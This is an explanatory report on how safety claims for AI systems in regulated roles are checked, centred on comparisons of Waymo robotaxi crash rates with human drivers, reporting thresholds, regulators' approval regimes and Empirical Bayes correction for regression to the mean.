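# How safety claims for AI systems in regulated roles are verified before anyone relies on them

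## What a safety claim says and who has to check it

A safety claim for an AI system is a statement that, over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions, the system causes less harm than a stated alternative, usually the people who do the work now. Companies make such claims for robotaxis, software that reads medical scans and systems that renew prescriptions. These are regulated roles, which someone may perform only with a public authority's permission or under its rules. An authority, hospital or passenger who accepts the claim may then rely on the system, letting its decisions or actions take effect without anyone checking each case.

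The developer usually holds the best evidence. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that mileage, detailed logs and the circumstances of failures are often available only to the organisation that builds or runs the system, which has an interest in the result. They ask for openness about data, definitions and the choice of comparison, so that others can repeat the work where possible. They do not conclude that outsiders should disregard a company's own analysis, since in many cases nobody else could produce a meaningful one. Anyone checking a claim must therefore first establish what the company has claimed.

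### Five things a percentage leaves out

Suppose a company announces that its AI cut injuries by 40%. A reader cannot test that claim without knowing which injuries the company counted, over how much use, what alternative it compared the AI with, and which operating conditions and software version the figure covers.

The figure can change a good deal depending only on which harm is counted. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By March 2026, it covered 220.6 million miles with no human driver in the car. Over those miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt and 94% fewer in which someone was seriously injured or killed.

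Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or patients seen. A fleet that doubles its mileage will probably have more crashes even if its driving improves, so a crash count alone is a poor measure of safety. The Standing General Order of NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Lin and colleagues note that these reports are useful for spotting incidents but are not enough to compare risk, because they lack a matching measure of exposure. The unit of exposure also matters, because a robotaxi drives empty between passengers and its harm per mile can therefore differ from its harm per trip.

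Operating conditions are the places, times, weather, users or patients a system is approved for. Engineers of automated vehicles call them the operational design domain. On 11 November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways but let the service on surface streets continue, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved Highway Patrol vehicles. The department called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets and leaves out freeways. The construction-zone incidents also would not have changed an injury rate, since Waymo says they caused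 no injuries or collisions.

The same episode shows why the software version matters. Waymo had paused freeway trips in May over its cars' behaviour in construction zones, and resumed them in late July after updating the software. A record of the cars' driving before the update could not establish how they would drive after it. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) notes that frequent updates change a system's behaviour, and recommends that organisations have a defined method for testing whether an updated model matches the one it replaces before it goes live. A company needs a long record to measure a rare harm, but a longer record is likely to mix more software versions.

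The last of the five, the comparator, is the group of people, system or earlier period that the company compares the AI with. Its effect on the claim is easiest to see in a calculation.

### Rates and rate ratios

A rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure. Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.91 for the human benchmark. Dividing the AI's rate by the comparator's gives the rate ratio:

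0.71 ÷ 3.91 ≈ 0.18

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark. Over 220.6 million miles, the human rate would have produced about 863 such crashes and Waymo's rate about 157. The company puts the difference at 707.

A claim of "40% fewer" corresponds to a rate ratio of 0.60. That ratio is the same whether harms fell from 10 to 6 per million miles or from 1 to 0.6, although the first change prevents ten times as much harm per mile. A reader therefore needs the two rates as well as their ratio. Waymo's figures by area, with the ratios worked out from them, show why:

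| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Rate ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 0.28 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | 0.21 | 79% |
| Atlanta area | 0.93 | 6.60 | 0.14 | 86% |

Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet their reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times as high. If the San Francisco cars were compared with Phoenix drivers, the reduction would shrink from 90% to about 66%. This is a good reason to use local benchmarks, as Waymo does, and it makes a percentage from one city a poor forecast for another.

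### What would have happened without the AI

Nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred if the AI had not been in use, so every safety claim uses an observable comparator instead.

A before-and-after comparison uses the period before a system was introduced as the baseline. A hospital that introduces scan-reading software in June might compare missed diagnoses in the following year with those in the year before. The comparison is sound only if nothing else important changed, such as the staff, the patients or the way the hospital records errors. The earlier year must also have been typical. If the hospital bought the software because of an exceptionally bad year, missed diagnoses would probably have fallen the next year anyway, through regression to the mean.

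In a side-by-side comparison, the analyst sets the AI's rates against those of its comparator over the same period. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article on 56.7 million miles of driverless operation, uses this method. The method avoids the problem of changes over time but assumes that the two groups faced similar conditions. Waymo tries to make the conditions similar by using crash data from the counties where it operates and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates tend to be higher late at night, but Waymo cannot fully match the time of day because the public mileage data are yearly averages.

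The hospital could use random assignment to send half of its scans through the software and half through the usual reading. The two groups of patients would then differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. This is the strongest of the designs, though its result still applies only to the patients and the software version in the trial. It is also harder to arrange on the road, where passengers choose their own rides.

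Even a well-matched comparison depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. Waymo uses all drivers in the areas it serves because, it says, this measures how its cars affect road safety as it is now. It names other possible benchmarks: an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard, people who drive the newest cars, and taxi or ride-hailing drivers. It has compared its system with the first two in separate studies. It says no public, verifiable source has both the crashes and the miles for professional drivers. The average driver is a sensible benchmark for a city that wants to know how robotaxis affect its injury figures. But the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober person with a new car cannot take the 82% as their own gain from switching to a robotaxi. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi or a bus needs a different comparison.

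### How regulators are involved

Public authorities differ mainly in when they examine the evidence and what they can do about it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before some later step, such as release, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Because the regulator can refuse permission and probably sets a higher bar than the firm would, the firm has reason to test more than it otherwise would. Such a regime also needs an identifiable product, a requirement that a drug molecule meets more easily than software that changes every few weeks.

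Cars in the European Union need approval before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines type approval as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant technical and administrative requirements. The authority may designate a laboratory, known as a technical service, to run the tests. According to the news service EUbusiness, the manufacturer supplies a dozen or more pre-production cars, and a certificate from the national authority then permits sale across the Union. Each later car comes with the manufacturer's own statement that it conforms to the approved type, and authorities spot-check vehicles already on the market. Aviation authorities also certify an aircraft's design before the aircraft may enter service.

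In the United States, how closely a medical device is scrutinised before sale depends on its risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through 510(k), a route for moderate-risk devices in which the agency determines that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. High-risk devices need a fuller approval with clinical evidence. The agency judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Since 2022, however, the law has let manufacturers submit a plan for later changes for advance review.

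NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025) states that the United States does not require type approval for road vehicles. Manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the law requires them to use "reasonable care" in doing so. The agency has tested vehicles for compliance since 1968, and it can require a recall when a vehicle fails to meet a standard or has a safety-related defect. Much of the government's scrutiny therefore comes after vehicles go on sale, and it depends on the agency learning of a problem.

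A third approach is to license the operation. California forbids a manufacturer to deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads until the California DMV has approved its application. Under rules set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial service. For light vehicles, each stage of testing takes at least 50,000 miles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are acceptably safe. Afterwards, the department can limit the size of the fleet, the places it serves, its speed or the weather in which it runs. The manufacturer of a robotaxi in Los Angeles must therefore certify the vehicle under federal law and also get the state's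 permit to operate it.

### Meeting a rule, being safer and doing without a check

A permit or certificate alone does not prove that a system is safer than a person. Even if a system is proven safer, the decision to stop monitoring it requires further evidence.

Meeting a rule shows only that a system does what the rule requires. A finding that a scan-reading device is substantially equivalent to an older one does not show whether patients do better with either. California's 50,000 miles of testing have a similar limit. At the human benchmark rate of 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about 0.2 such crashes over that distance. Most human drivers would complete it without injuring anyone, so a car that does the same has not been shown to be safer than they are. The rule may still be good, because tests and a safety case can expose faults that a crash count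 would miss.

The comparative question is whether the system is safer than the alternative, and answering it requires all five parts of the claim. Whether a person may stop checking is a further question, because the answer depends on what would happen to the errors that person now catches.

Waymo's "rider-only" miles are driven with no one behind the steering wheel, so the record from those miles shows what happens without a driver there to intervene. In a driver-supervised system, the software steers and brakes while a person watches the road and must take over when needed, so the record measures the two together. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 out of 100. The record will show one uncorrected mistake per 100,000 miles. If the driver stops watching, that rate rises a hundredfold, although the software has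 not changed. A company could truthfully report that drivers crash less with the software than without it, which would support using the software under supervision but would not be evidence that the driver can safely look away.

American law on medical software already relies on this distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress excluded certain programs that advise clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's authority. One condition is that the program must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation. The exemption therefore depends on clinicians being able to check the advice. If in practice they accept every recommendation without checking it, patients are relying on software that the FDA never had to examine.

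## Counting harms so that the AI and its comparator match

A rate ratio is fair only if the same event would be counted on both sides. The raw American data on driverless cars don't meet this condition. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact between their cars and something else, whereas people generally report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage is substantial, and often not even then. Most of the work in a crash comparison goes into matching the two reporting thresholds, meaning how serious an event must be before someone has to report it.

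A good example is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. The study compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The researchers began with the 1,692 reports that companies filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. These described only 977 separate incidents, because companies send in updates and two firms may each have to report the same crash. General Motors, for instance, filed duplicates for its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise.

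They then read the written account of each incident and removed 239, about a quarter. In 107 of these the automation was not driving, 88 happened off public roads, and 76 were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching the car. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups. They also removed two others whose accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

To match the thresholds, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to police, ignoring the company name on the car and the cost of its sensors. A rule based on repair costs would have biased the comparison against the robotaxis, because a light knock can ruin an expensive exposed sensor and leave the car unable to drive itself. The researchers considered the kind of impact, the injuries and the likely reason for any tow. They always counted a crash if an airbag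 deployed, but usually not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They kept the yeses and maybes, which made 159 crashes, or 22% of the total. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, including 64 with no driver. Cruise's driverless cars were in 41, but the study gives no rate for Cruise because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

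For human drivers, the researchers used police records from Arizona, California and Texas and federal estimates of miles driven. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet run. The calculation is then short:

Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Rate ratio: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% fewer

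| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure, which also appears in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is based on two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55% above, so the figure isn't evidence that the cars drive worse in Austin. The San Francisco figure is based on enough crashes to be taken more seriously, and at 35% it is far below the 90% that Waymo reports for injury crashes in the same city.

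### How much depends on the threshold

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about what people would report. The table below keeps the mileage and the human rate of 4.06 fixed and changes only which of Waymo's driverless crashes count.

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.45 | 1.83 |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
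| Those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

An analyst who divided all 372 crashes by the mileage and compared the result with police data would conclude that Waymo's cars crash 83% more often than people do. Many of the extra crashes are very slight. Waymo estimates that 41% of the collisions it reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

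Counting only the clear cases would have given a reduction of 88%. Teoh and colleagues chose to include the unclear cases as well, which made the result less favourable to Waymo.

The researchers also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had marked no, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the yeses. The percentages rise in the expected order, which suggests that the coding was consistent. The researchers also infer that they may have counted more crashes than the police heard about, but this is less convincing, because their percentages imply roughly 180 crashes with some police involvement, against the 159 they counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes, and using that number would cut the reduction from 68% to about 59%. This is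 only a rough test, since an officer can attend a crash without filing a report, but it gives some idea of how much the result could change if the researchers had used a different threshold for counting a crash.

### Crashes that people never report

According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Some drivers don't report a crash because they fear a higher insurance premium. A robotaxi company, by contrast, has sensors that record each impact and risks trouble with its regulator if it doesn't report them.

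This difference in reporting makes the AI look worse than it is. Suppose people and an equally safe robotaxi fleet each have ten injury crashes over the same distance, but people report only seven and the fleet reports all ten. The rate ratio would be 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.4, although the true ratio is 1. If a company left out some of its own crashes, that would push the ratio down instead.

One remedy is to count only the AI's crashes that people would report, as IIHS did. Some bias against the AI probably remains, because real drivers hide some crashes that a reasonable person would report.

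Another remedy is to adjust the human count upward for unreported harms. Waymo does this for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of them go unreported, which would make the true number nearly 1.5 times the number in police records. By June 2026, Waymo reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a corrected human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily put a margin of error on the 32% and that under-reporting may vary from city to city.

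Raising the human count to include unreported crashes works less well for minor crashes. If police records contain half of all human crashes, the human rate doubles to 8.1 and the ratio for all 372 Waymo crashes falls from 1.83 to 0.92. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, this approach assumes that the crashes people don't report to the police resemble the minor incidents that robotaxi companies must report. Some of these incidents involve contact so slight that there is little reason to think people would even remember it.

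Analysts can avoid part of the problem by counting an outcome that is hard to overlook, such as airbag deployment. Waymo's rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was 0.29 per million miles, against 1.61 for the human benchmark, again 82% lower. Waymo does not adjust this benchmark for unreported human crashes, so the comparison is more likely to understate the difference than to exaggerate it.

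### Matching the units

Even with matched thresholds, an analyst can mistakenly compare crashed vehicles with crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human benchmark must count crashed vehicles too. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If IIHS had compared crashed robotaxis with human crashes, at about 1.8 vehicles per crash, its 68% reduction would have shrunk to about 43%.

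The mistake has been common. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper on human crash rates, identifies six earlier studies whose police-data benchmarks did not count vehicles. Several also used a single national rate for all roads and vehicle types, although on freeways alone, human drivers in Atlanta have nearly 3.5 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

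Problems of this kind led to the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which grew out of a two-day meeting in January 2024, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives recommendations for studies that compare the crash record of automated vehicles with a human benchmark. These include matching where and how the vehicles drive, how severe the crashes are and how people report them, analyzing the data in several ways, and making the result reproducible by others.

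The checklist recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because the same gain in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the crash rate. Raising the distance between crashes from 250,000 to 500,000 miles cuts the crash rate by 50%, while raising it from 750,000 to 1 million miles cuts it by 25%.

Employees of Waymo, Cruise, the reinsurer Swiss Re, IIHS and several universities helped write the checklist, so some of them were writing rules for their own studies. This matters less because a reader can check whether a study counted vehicles or left out freeways without trusting the people who wrote the rules.

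### What Waymo and Swiss Re found

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million driverless miles to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues give its rate of police-reported crashes as 55% below the human rate, and this is the company figure most comparable to their own 68%.

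Waymo's later study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% below the human benchmark. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than people in any type. By June 2026, Waymo's online figures covered 271.3 million miles, nearly five times as many, and the intersection figure was still 96%.

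Swiss Re has led two studies with Waymo that count insurance claims instead of crashes. They use third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the insurer of the car they hold responsible. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. Waymo reports that the second, at about 25 million miles, found reductions of 88% for property damage and 92% for bodily injury. When the researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

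| Estimate | Driverless miles (millions) | Harm counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Crashes a person would or might report | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Injury crashes | 81% |
| Waymo | 271 | Injury crashes | 82% |
| Waymo | 271 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% |
| Waymo | 271 | Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25 | Property-damage claims | 88% |
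| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25 | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |

### Where the estimates agree and why their size differs

All of these estimates show a reduction, but they differ in size partly because they count different harms. The reduction is smallest when minor crashes are included, and one reason is that Waymo's cars have less influence over some of the crashes they are in. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40% less often. Because they were hit from behind just 13 times, IIHS could not rule out that the true reduction in those crashes was zero.

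Liability claims largely leave out such crashes, since a driver who hits a stationary car from behind rarely has a claim against it. IIHS judged Waymo's car the main contributor in only 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. This probably explains why the reductions in the Swiss Re studies are so large. Those studies count only harm for which someone holds the car responsible, so they should not replace a count of all the crashes a robotaxi is in.

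The IIHS and Waymo estimates for injury crashes are almost identical, at 81% and 82%, but the underlying figures differ. The IIHS rates below include fatal crashes, though Waymo's cars had none in the period.

| Area | IIHS: Waymo v human | Reduction | Waymo's figures: Waymo v human | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 v 1.36 | 82% | 0.56 v 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 v 1.28 | 76% | 0.67 v 6.71 | 90% |
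| Los Angeles | 0.39 v 1.75 | 78% | 0.86 v 2.49 | 65% |
| All areas | 0.28 v 1.51 | 81% | 0.67 v 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts more than twice as many injury crashes per mile for its own cars as IIHS does. It includes every crash with a reported injury, however minor, while IIHS dropped those that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is also about two and a half times as high as the IIHS one, so the two differences nearly cancel out when the cars are compared with human drivers.

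In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is a little over 1.4 times the IIHS rate, about what the correction for unreported crashes alone would produce. In San Francisco, it is more than five times the IIHS rate. Geography is the most likely explanation for most of the San Francisco gap. IIHS used the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's driverless service did not operate at the time. Waymo's county benchmark is weighted towards the neighbourhoods its cars use most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

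Waymo's method should match the driving better, but IIHS's is simpler and leaves fewer choices to the company under study. For San Francisco, it is reasonable to accept that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than people, but it is much less clear whether the reduction is closer to 76% or 90%. The IIHS figure there is based on five crashes, and the two sets of figures cover different years.

The IIHS and Waymo figures also disagree on cyclists. IIHS found a crash rate 19% above the human rate, but from only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from well below the human rate to several times higher. Waymo's larger record, which is better evidence here, has 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, where the benchmark predicts 65. IIHS also notes that companies must report even very slight contacts with cyclists and pedestrians, which police data tend to miss.

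The IIHS and Waymo estimates agree, which is reassuring about the method, but the confirmation is not fully independent. IIHS made its own judgements about the crashes and built its own human benchmark, but its crash reports and driverless mileage came from Waymo. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction. An outside audit of the mileage would therefore add more than another analysis of the same data.

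A good result against the average driver also doesn't show how the cars compare with a careful one. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues cite an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Applying that estimate to the IIHS figures gives careful drivers a rate of about 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars roughly half that. The estimate comes from national data, so the result is only approximate for these cities.

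### Comparing the mix of crashes without mileage

Most automated vehicle companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore examines what kinds of crashes automated vehicles have when they crash. This analysis does not require mileage, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA.

Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and compared the 828 from before 2025 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crashes by type from their written accounts. To deal with the reporting threshold, Jang used two kinds of definition: one required an injury of at least a certain severity, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other included crashes a reasonable person would report, much as IIHS had done. Jang claims a difference only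 where it appears under both.

Two differences passed this test. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human-driven crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The single-vehicle result is more secure. Jang checked the model's work against coded fields in the reports and found that the model had put too many crashes in that category, so correcting the error makes the difference larger. The reports have no field that can check the turning crashes in the same way.

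Jang also examined who hit whom in rear-end crashes. Human drivers strike another vehicle as often as they are struck, while automated vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. This fits the IIHS data, in which Waymo's cars struck 2 vehicles from behind and were struck 13 times. The method assumes that cars get hit in proportion to how much they drive. A robotaxi that brakes abruptly could be hit from behind more often and so look better by this measure, although Jang found no sign of this.

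The mix of crash types cannot show whether a fleet is safe. If a company's cars had every type of crash twice as often as human drivers, the mix would be the same as the human one. A small share of single-vehicle crashes could mean that the cars rarely leave the road or that they have many more crashes of other types. The mileage studies resolve this ambiguity for Waymo, whose single-vehicle crash rate IIHS put 85% below the human rate, but not for companies that keep their mileage private.

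Jang's paper is perhaps most useful for the errors it exposes in the federal data:

- **Operator coding.** Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "None" gets 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's. A conclusion about driverless cars in general would then really be about one company.
- **Towing.** In the full set, 791 crashes ended with a tow for the automated vehicle alone, and 159 with a tow for the other vehicle. Companies collect a car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. If any tow makes a crash serious, reversing crashes appear to be 10.3 times as large a share as among human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, none remain.
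- **Empty vehicles.** About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of human ones and 28% of driverless ones, but in 44% of those where the driverless car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

Empty cars also affect the injury rates from IIHS and Waymo. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and 25 of those 31 were recorded as damage-only, compared with 18 of the 33 with people aboard. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injury as often as those of occupied cars, the 81% reduction would fall to roughly 74%. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and that the airbag figures show a similar reduction. This is a good answer to the charge that empty cars explain the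 whole result. For a city, having fewer people in harm's way is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add much traffic. For a passenger, the airbag figures or those for occupied cars are more relevant.

IIHS says that reading every account by hand will not be practical as fleets grow. A language model is an obvious substitute, but it makes its own errors. Companies write the accounts, and the model's answers tended to follow their framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Jang therefore used the recorded contact point for the rear-end result. The accounts also omit details. The model marked 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not worth reporting because the text never mentioned the airbag. A person or model relying on the text alone will miss some serious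 crashes.

### An evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose a more general safeguard called an evaluation contract. Before using operating data to compare an AI with something else, the evaluator would state the harm, exposure, conditions and comparator, as any complete safety claim should. The evaluator would also explain why the chosen event measures the capability in question, how events get into the data, who can access the data, and how independent the evaluation is. The RAVE checklist covers much of this for crash studies, while the contract is meant for any deployed AI, including medical systems.

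The contract can already rule out some comparisons. A ranking of Waymo, Cruise and Amazon's Zoox by the number of crashes in the federal files would fail because two of the three have no published mileage to divide by. The contract is less useful for choosing between the IIHS and Waymo figures for San Francisco. Both studies state their outcomes, miles, areas and sources, so both could satisfy it while disagreeing about the size of the reduction. Lin and colleagues describe the contract as conceptual and leave specific procedures to future work.

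Matching the counts requires developers to decide what to record before a system goes into use, since missing information may be impossible to recover later. Suppose pharmacists at a clinic review every prescription that an AI renews but only occasionally review those that doctors renew. The clinic would find a larger share of the AI's errors than of the doctors', just as the federal files contain a larger share of robotaxis' scrapes than of human drivers', and later analysis could not reliably recover the doctors' missing errors. Reviewing a random sample of both from the start would solve the problem.

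The contract needs a rule for results that depend on the evaluator's choices before it can be a test that a claim passes or fails. Jang's practice of claiming only what holds under every reasonable definition would be a good rule. Under it, Waymo's claim to have fewer injury crashes than the average driver in the areas studied passes, because it still holds with a different threshold, with a different benchmark, or without the correction for unreported crashes, but a claim of exactly 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco does not pass.

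## Regression to the mean in before-and-after claims

Even when an analyst counts harms the same way before and after an AI system is introduced, regression to the mean can make the comparison show a gain that the AI did not produce. The risk is common because organisations seldom choose at random when to buy a safety system. A hospital might introduce software that warns of deteriorating patients after a year of high mortality on one ward, or a haulage company might fit cameras that monitor its drivers after a run of crashes. Chance probably contributed to those bad results, and it is unlikely to contribute as much the next year.

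In *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, a guide for American highway agencies, Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar (2016) demonstrate regression to the mean with simulated roads. They generated ten years of crashes at sites where nothing changed, then picked the 50 sites with the most crashes in the first five years. Crashes at those sites fell 30%, from 338 in the first five years to 237 in the next five. At the 50 sites with the fewest crashes in the first five years, the total rose from 180 to 219. If an engineer had installed a useless device at the 50 worst sites after the first five years, it would have appeared to reduce crashes.

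### Calculating the expected fall

How much a bad site should improve without any intervention depends on how much sites really differ. Suppose a city's junctions average m incidents a year. Each junction has its own true rate, the average it would show over a long time if conditions never changed. Statisticians often describe the spread of these true rates with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, here with mean m and shape k. The variance of the true rates is m²/k, so a small k means that the junctions differ a lot. The count at a junction in any one year varies around its true rate according to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, whose variance equals its mean.

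Now suppose one junction records x incidents. Before anyone sees the count, the plausibility of a true rate λ is proportional to λ^(k−1) × e^(−kλ/m). The probability of x incidents at that rate is proportional to λ^x × e^(−λ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(k+x−1) × e^(−λ(1+k/m))

This is another gamma distribution, and its mean is (k + x) ÷ (1 + k/m). The same quantity can be written as

Expected count = w × m + (1 − w) × x, where w = 1 ÷ (1 + m/k)

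The expected count is thus a weighted average of the junction's own record and the average for similar junctions. The weight on the average for similar junctions, w, is the share of the variation in yearly counts that comes from chance. If all the variation is chance, w is 1 and the expected count is simply that average. If the real differences between junctions are very large, w is close to 0 and the expected count is close to the junction's own record.

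Take m = 4 and k = 4. Chance and real differences each contribute 4 to the variance of the counts, so w is 0.5. A junction with 12 incidents last year should expect 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 next year if the city leaves it alone. Suppose the city installs an AI system there and 7 incidents occur:

Naive gain: (12 − 7) ÷ 12 = 42%

Corrected gain: (8 − 7) ÷ 8 = 12.5%

Even the 12.5% is very weak evidence that the system works. Under the same assumptions, about 48% of untreated junctions with 12 incidents in one year would have 7 or fewer in the next.

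This calculation is called the Empirical Bayes method, and Ezra Hauer did much to establish it in road safety research. It is "empirical" because m and k come from data on other sites. *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (Hauer, 1990) explains that if every site had the same true rate, the variance of the counts would equal their mean, so any excess variance measures the real differences between sites. Among some 10,000 similar American railway crossings, the mean was 0.0181 accidents a year and the variance was 0.0199, so the variance due to real differences between crossings was 0.0018.

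The hard part is deciding which sites are similar. Hauer gives the example of Mr Smith, a 22-year-old driver in Ontario. The average was 0.0606 accidents a year for all the province's drivers, 0.0840 for 22-year-olds, and 0.1152 for 22-year-old men, nearly twice the figure for all drivers. Hauer accepts that choosing the group always involves some judgement. If junctions with similar traffic to the one above really average 8 incidents a year, with k still 4, the expected count rises from 8 to 10.7 and the corrected gain from 12.5% to 34%. A company that wants a large corrected gain therefore has a reason to compare its site with dangerous ones, while a critic has a reason to compare it with safer ones.

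### How much a longer baseline helps

With n years of baseline data, the weight on the group average falls to 1 ÷ (1 + nm/k). Suppose the junction had 8 incidents in each of the four years before its bad year. Its five-year average is then 8.8, w is one-sixth, and the expected count is again 8. An analyst who compared the 7 incidents with the five-year average, without correction, would report a gain of 20% instead of 42%.

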